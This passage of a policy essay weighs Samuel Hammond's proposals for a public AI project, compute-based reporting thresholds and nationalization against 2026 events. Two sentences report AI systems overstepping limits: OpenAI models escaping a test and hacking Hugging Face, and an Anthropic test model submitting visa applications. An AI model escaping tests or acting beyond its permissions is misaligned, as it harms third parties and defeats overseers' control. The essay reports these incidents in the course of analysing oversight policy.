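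Hammond and Mowshowitz differed more over the states. Hammond wanted states to modernize their own agencies and set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try products under relaxed rules, but he did not want a patchwork of state AI safety laws. Mowshowitz didn't want a patchwork either, but he supported a California bill, SB 1047, because somebody had to act and Congress would not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois followed. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, describes laws in all three states on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The states now require much of the disclosure that Hammond wanted the federal government to require. This favors Mowshowitz's view, though he also worried that California might not defer to a federal law once one passed. Khan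 sees the opposite danger, that if Congress overrides the state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, nobody will be enforcing anything.

### Training compute as a measure of capability

Hammond calls training compute "an imperfect but robust proxy" for what a model can do, and he values its simplicity. Mowshowitz thought this proxy would err only on the side of caution. If someone wasted a lot of computation on a weak model, they would have to file an unnecessary report, which he considered a minor burden.

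A threshold of 10^26 operations could also miss frontier models. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10^26 FLOPs") reports that he attributed recent gains largely to better algorithms. Had the 2023 order still been in force, its reporting rule for models would have missed most of the 2026 Claude releases.

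The largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. In a discussion under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement does not rule out that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable used more. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters a model uses at a time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training. For the Claude Opus 4 models, Nesov had guessed 650 billion parameters and 120 tokens for each parameter, or about 3×10^26 operations. After the disclosure he revised this to perhaps 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each, or about 7×10^25. His two estimates for the same models fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Without disclosure, officials would also struggle to tell who had crossed it.

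Nesov also guesses that training improvements in 2026 made each operation worth about three earlier ones. If so, a company could reproduce a 3×10^26 model with 10^26 operations, and another improvement of the same size would take it well below the threshold. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June and expects the change to cover more of its own models than of most other developers'. That tenfold cut would offset only about two threefold improvements. Hammond's 2023 proposal anticipated the problem by having officials lower the threshold as training became more efficient, but they would have to keep lowering it.

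The gap has already mattered in California. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

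Hammond's claim is stronger if the threshold is used to identify companies. He proposed it as a temporary way to "pick out the AGI labs", and a lab has to cross it only once. If a single large run brought all of a company's models under oversight, the smaller and more efficient ones would no longer escape. Total spending might identify the labs even more reliably. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 model, so it fell below both of the thresholds discussed in 2024. But Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total covers more than training, but it is large enough to distinguish Anthropic from any startup.

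### What the government has built instead

President Trump signed a new AI order on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* traces the change from Biden's mandate to a voluntary framework. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has agencies build a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. According to GMF's *A Tap on the Brakes?*, an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after AI companies objected.

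| Measure | What brings a model or company under it | What the company does | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's theses, May 2024 | Training compute, or a run costing over $100 million | Discloses its work and tests for safety | Yes |
| Executive order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Reports on training, security and test results | Yes, until January 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for some duties | Publishes a safety framework and reports serious incidents | Yes |
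| Executive order, June 2026 | Skill at cyberattacks in a classified test | Gives officials early access | No |

The June order improves on Hammond's design in one respect, because testing a model directly will catch a dangerous one even if little computation went into it. But officials can test a model only once it exists, whereas a company can report the size of a training run before it starts. The order's test also covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The order also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory license or approval for new models.

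The companies themselves proposed more. According to Khan, OpenAI's plan, also published on 2 June, would require a federal evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a model. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or reverse releases that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. Both plans depend on federal staff who can keep up with every release, and Khan finds that the government lacks the state capacity to do this because it is short of model access, methods and talent. Hammond's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, has concentrated on a different part of the state capacity problem. *America's defenders need an AI fast lane*, which it published, calls for a practical way for agencies to buy the best American models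 for cyber defense.

Voluntary disclosure has also proved limited. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that the world can't see inside AI labs, and published three kinds of figures about itself in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That is a reasonable commercial worry, but the confidential disclosure to officials that Hammond proposed in 2023 would largely address it.

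The administration has shown that it can compel AI companies to act when it wants to. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended access to both three days later to comply with Commerce Department export controls. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Willison (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5. The episode fits Hammond's forecast of a high-variance presidency, and it shows that when officials have discretion but no settled procedure, the result can be a sudden shutdown as well as neglect.

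### Whether superintelligence is a choice

In Part VI, Hammond distinguishes AI in general, whose spread he considers inevitable, from a unified superintelligence, which he calls "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". He thinks two or three American companies drive the race toward superintelligence and have real freedom to choose what they do next. In his view, superintelligence would be destabilizing even if alignment proved easy, because it would threaten the state's authority. He also expects that people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and solve fusion without building a superintelligence. In Part V, he adds that the path developers take matters more than their speed, except that going too fast leaves no time to change paths.

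Mowshowitz agreed that a few companies had the choice in 2024 but asked how long it would last as pressure grew. He expected superintelligence to be extremely difficult to avoid entirely. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier labs described the same pressure when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together. In September, company leaders made new commitments on a slowdown, which the Atlantic Council discusses in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

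The proposals of November 2026 were more specific. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed common limits based partly on it, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare release of its loss curves"). A lab would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This is a serious gap, since Hammond had predicted in Part III that AI would need reinforcement learning or something like it to surpass human reasoning.

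Anthropic also acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The AI Futures Project modeled the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The pause on releases is better evidence of freedom, since it means forgoing sales. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic already had an unreleased model in November that scored well above its best public one, so capability kept growing inside the company despite the pause.

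Anthropic has since talked with OpenAI about pacing, according to 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) ("Anthropic has talked with OpenAI about the pace of frontier models"). The leading companies do have choices, as Hammond thought. But the one company that has slowed its training so far has done so by weeks, and turning back from superintelligence would require all of them to hold back for years.

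Hammond has claimed that superintelligence is a choice. He complicated that claim in November 2026, when he announced his program's new name and wrote that current models are already superintelligent "by any commonsense definition". If so, the companies made their choice before anyone agreed on a limit. But Hammond was using the word for persistent, goal-directed agents that beat human experts in several ways, and in the same announcement he treated "true" superintelligence as still to come. The unified system he warned about in 2024 is closer to what the word usually means, so both statements can be right.

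The change of word affects policy. In 2024 Hammond advised against comprehensive statutes while the categories were still changing, and now he wants policymakers to develop "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations". A ban on superintelligence that used his November definition would outlaw products already on sale. If lawmakers used the stricter meaning, a company could obey the ban while its models took over most of its research.

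## Whether a public project could direct or outpace private companies

A government could have the power to stop or redirect AI companies' work without being able to do that work itself, just as the Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the US market that it could not have invented. Hammond's Manhattan Project would require both abilities, because officials would direct what the frontier labs do with their most powerful models and the public side would also build models ahead of the market. Governments are able to direct companies' work far more often than they are able to do it themselves.

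Hammond does not appear to have said outright that a public project could build stronger models sooner than private companies. He came closest in the May 2023 post for the Foundation for American Innovation, where he wrote that public spending would reveal what models can do "years before they are economical". That claim is about cost, and it leaves open whether the government or a company would finish first if the company paid for the same training run.

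### A government that cannot build its own cloud

Four months after proposing the project, Hammond described a future government that could not carry it out. In his scenario for 2036 to 2039, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, the federal government hands projects on the scale of Manhattan and Apollo to companies such as Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and "couldn't even build its own cloud infrastructure if it wanted to." Yet the five functions of his 2023 project included a government cloud for training models and guarded federal data centers.

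One way to reconcile Hammond's scenario with his proposal is by their dates. The scenario is what he expects if government barely changes, while in the proposal he calls for it to change at once. But his forecast for the late 2030s was already close to true when he wrote in 2023, because the government was buying cloud services from private companies. The CIA hired Amazon to build a cloud in 2013, and in 2022 the Pentagon split contracts worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

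Hammond also makes the decline look steeper than it was. He writes that the government ran the Manhattan and Apollo projects in-house, but companies did much of the work on both. DuPont built the plutonium reactors, and Grumman built the lunar lander. The government's contribution included officers and engineers who could specify the work, check it and replace a contractor who failed. A government can own a data center it did not build, but it will struggle to run a project there if none of its employees understand the work.

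Hammond would address the shortage by borrowing the labs' engineers. This solves much of the construction problem, because people who know how to build a training cluster would be building it. It helps officials less with directing the project. Suppose the engineers say that a certain safety test would take six months and reveal nothing. An official who has never trained a model can't tell whether that is true, and the engineers' employer would prefer to skip the test. Hammond also proposes bringing in independent alignment groups, which would partly solve this problem because their researchers could check the labs' claims without working for the labs.

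Staff borrowed from private labs could make a public project about as good as those labs, but not faster unless the companies stopped doing the same work themselves. Hammond's Red tier would stop them by forbidding the largest training runs outside federal buildings. The public project would then lead because the law had removed its American competitors, though a company abroad could still overtake it.

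### Money, chips and power

Hammond called the $24 billion cost of the original Manhattan Project "pocket change for the US government", a sixth of what the country lost to unemployment-insurance fraud during the pandemic. That sum is now small compared with private spending on AI. Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate the company alone would spend $24 billion in a little over seven months. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control the labs, puts private funding for the frontier industry at more than $1 trillion.

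The United States could still afford to match one lab. At that rate, Anthropic's bill is about $40 billion a year, or a little over 0.5 percent of federal spending. The bigger difficulty is that Congress must approve the money, while a lab can spend the revenue from this year's model on the next one.

Private funding also weakens the original reason for the project. *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), an article in Foreign Affairs, observes that private capital has been sufficient to pay for AI's advances. When investors fund training years before the revenue arrives, there are fewer models worth studying that no company would build. The best remaining candidates are models deliberately trained to misbehave, and many of those experiments do not need a record-size training run.

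Hammond's only suggestion on chips was that a government already subsidizing chip factories should add some public procurement. In his September essay, he predicted that energy and capital would hold AI back around 2028 to 2031 and that new data centers would go up too slowly. *The AI Grand Bargain* cites an estimate by Anthropic that AI in the United States will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. OpenAI's Stargate plan budgeted $500 billion for 10 gigawatts of data centers. At that price, $24 billion would buy about half a gigawatt, or one percent of the estimated need.

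Washington does have advantages besides money. It controls land and permits, and *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House website, lists a July 2025 order to speed up federal permitting for data centers. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders first. While chips are scarce, using this power to get them would speed up a public project and slow down its private rivals by leaving them fewer chips.

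The government relies heavily on private companies even to build its own supercomputers. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory that it would build with Nvidia and Oracle. Earlier that year, Elon Musk's xAI had installed about twice as many chips at a single site in Memphis. Public money can get a project near the frontier, but private companies would still do most of the building.

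### Staff and security

Ordinary federal hiring could not staff a frontier lab. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell investments. The main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. A researcher with several million dollars of a lab's stock would probably have to sell it before taking a job that involved overseeing that lab.

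Staff on loan to a joint venture could keep their salary and stock, which gets around the obstacles but leaves in place the conflict of interest that the divestment rules exist to prevent. Mahmood wants Congress to fund the US Tech Force, which brings technologists into government, create a part-time reserve for it, and establish a special hiring authority for AI experts. Such programs could plausibly supply the people who check the labs' work, but running a rival lab would take many more. They would also have to come willingly, because a government can compel a company to sign a contract but can't stop its engineers from resigning.

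A new public lab would also start behind the private companies. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* describes how US companies use their best models to improve the next generation, reinvest their revenue in computing and restrict what competitors can see. Leicht expects the lag of roughly four months between the frontier and its followers to grow. His concern is Europe, and in *The Moonshot* he concludes that no single middle power could pay for its own frontier project. The United States has the money and has jurisdiction over the leading labs. Its quickest route to a public frontier model would therefore be to take or license a private one, so its ability to outpace the companies would depend on its ability to direct them.

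Security is the input for which a public project has the strongest case, given the RAND finding in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* about the theft of model weights. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for standards for high-security data centers. SCSP's *Winning the AI Race* describes these as protecting defense and intelligence work against insiders as well as foreign states.

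But moving a model to a federal site doesn't make it safe. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, data center executives and people who had run hacking campaigns for governments. It reports severe security weaknesses at frontier AI labs and warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

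Tight security also makes it harder to borrow the labs' staff. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who normally cannot hold a US security clearance. Hammond wanted some of the sites to be top secret but did not explain what would happen to these researchers. The original Manhattan Project depended heavily on émigré scientists, and one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave its bomb designs to the Soviet Union. A new project would have to exclude some of the best researchers or accept some risk of espionage.

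### What the law lets officials do

The Defense Production Act would supply some of the legal power that Hammond's joint venture needs. It gives competitors a defense against antitrust suits when they make approved voluntary agreements for national defense. Three willing labs could probably share safety plans under such an agreement, but forcing unwilling labs into a joint research program would be much harder to justify legally. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

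A more recent dispute was over contract terms. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "any lawful use" of its models, but the company insisted on keeping restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but a federal court blocked the designation. This dispute and the export controls that halted two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest that officials can stop a sale more easily than they can make a company work on their terms.

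The dispute also casts doubt on Hammond's assumption that government control would make the labs safer, because the government was pressing a company to drop its self-imposed limits. Hammond wanted to put his project in a civilian department, away from the Pentagon. That would reduce the danger, but a president determined to use the models for surveillance could probably move the project or replace its leaders.

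### Hammond on nationalization

Talk of nationalizing AI companies was common by 2026, including among people who run them. In March Sam Altman said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Alex Karp, the head of the defense software company Palantir, had warned other executives that nationalization was gaining momentum. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of major AI companies, paid into a public fund that would hold voting shares and board seats.

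Ufberg's Fast Company article *What AI nationalization could really look like* reports that Hammond considers it implausible that the government would buy the leading AI companies outright, partly because they have become so expensive. In Ufberg's paraphrase, Hammond also thinks the government would likely damage what it was trying to control. He thinks Washington is much more likely to steer the companies through procurement rules, military contracts, export controls and security designations. This is soft nationalization, meaning government control without ownership.

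Hammond's June 2026 forecast is in tension with his 2023 proposal. If officials would damage a lab by owning it, they might also damage one by compelling it to work in government buildings. He may still want the joint venture, since he was predicting what Washington will do rather than recommending it. But soft nationalization is much more consistent with his view that state capacity is weak, because the companies keep their staff and management, and the government needs only enough expertise to set conditions and check that companies meet them.

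*Soft Nationalization* reaches a similar conclusion, calling a consolidated government project legally, politically and practically unlikely in an industry with tens of thousands of participants. Purchasing gives officials some of the leverage they would need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that what governments and other large buyers require over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale. But a lab with many private customers can still refuse, as Anthropic did, so contracts alone are a weak defense against a dangerous training run.

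Hammond was more open to sharing the profits. He did not endorse the senator's tax or the board seats, but he saw a plausible case for "nationalizing part of the upside" through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on the public's behalf. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders are skeptical. They expect that a government holding AI stock would adopt policies that protect its investment, and they prefer energy taxes and publicly built AI.

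This objection matters for oversight. If a public fund held 10% of a company worth $1 trillion and officials blocked a release that investors were counting on, a 5% fall in the share price would cost the fund $5 billion. The officials might still make the right decision, but they would face pressure from people expecting a dividend. The problem would be smaller if the shares carried no votes and the safety agency didn't control the fund.

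In August, Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argue that both companies began as safer alternatives to corporate AI but gave in to the same market incentives, and that the companies' models could serve democratic values under public ownership. A company that investors have abandoned would be cheap to buy, which addresses half of Hammond's objection, but not the worry that the government would run it badly.

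Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has long defended the opposite default, "permissionless innovation", under which people are free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they will cause serious harm. On this view, government ownership would replace many independent experiments with one set of official priorities. The argument is strong for ordinary AI products, which customers can abandon if they are bad, but weaker for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because the harm would be too great to risk learning by trial and error. Hammond's tiers divide the work along much the same line.

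### A race to AGI, and the risk of sabotage

Hammond's proposal shares its name with a very different plan. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The commission wanted a government project to reach AGI before China, whereas Hammond mainly wanted to learn how to control such systems.

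The commission's project would still have depended on companies. The commission recommended multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center firms, and the highest priority rating for the supplies they needed. So even the best-known official call for a Manhattan Project was a plan to win by paying private companies to go faster. Paying them is a reasonable way to add chips and power, but it gives officials little control over what the companies build unless the contracts include safety conditions.

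Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected to such a race in their 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks told Lawfare that they were responding partly to the idea of a Manhattan Project in which the United States would extend its lead and then build superintelligence. They argue that a rival would try to stop the project. If Chinese leaders believed that an American system would soon give Washington decisive power over them, they could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, strike its data centers. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project.

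Chinese officials could reasonably fear Hammond's version too, because from outside, an air-gapped federal site that trains the most powerful models for safety research looks much like one that trains them for war. His Red tier would also concentrate the largest training runs at a few known sites, so one successful attack could stop most of the country's frontier work.

The argument that rivals would sabotage a public project also has weak points. A rival would have to know that a breakthrough was near, which is difficult when so much progress comes from better algorithms, and accept the risk of retaliation. Private data centers are already targets for the same reasons. The threat of sabotage is a stronger objection to an openly declared race than to a project that tells other governments what it is doing. In October 2026, Hammond's foundation called a US-China hotline for superintelligence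 "a great step forward".

Lawfare has also published an argument for using the Apollo program as the model instead. Apollo was ambitious and expensive, but a civilian agency ran it in public, and anyone could see whether it reached its goal. That openness could reassure a rival and let outside scientists check the results, but it would also give away research that a secret project could protect. China might also fear for its survival if it lost a race to AGI, whereas the Soviet Union could lose the race to the Moon without that fear.

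Apollo is a better precedent for interpretability research and shared safety tests, where the country gains little by keeping results from others. Programs like Apollo are also expensive. NASA took about 4.4% of federal spending at its peak in 1966, a share equal to roughly $300 billion a year today.

### The Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

The nearest thing to a national AI project so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort to apply AI to science, joining 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories. It shows that the Energy Department, Hammond's preferred agency in 2023, can bring companies and government scientists together. But the mission focuses on using AI for science and gives officials no control over companies'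 training runs, so it doesn't test whether government can outpace private AI labs.

The Super Intelligence Force is less like Hammond's plan than its name suggests. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a task force that coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. It followed a voluntary accord with AI executives. When the accord was unveiled, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). One of the task force's aims is to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

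The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Its leaders also told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon will build a system for labs to report such incidents. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

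Reporting of this kind could help officials steer the labs, particularly if they learn about a problem before a model goes on sale. It is less certain that they can agree on what to do next. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Cabinet factions so divided that reconciling them is part of the task force's job. Groves, by contrast, could settle most disputes himself. However, Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, runs the federal personnel office, which gives him some influence over the hiring rules that keep AI experts out of government, although lifting the pay caps would take an act of Congress.
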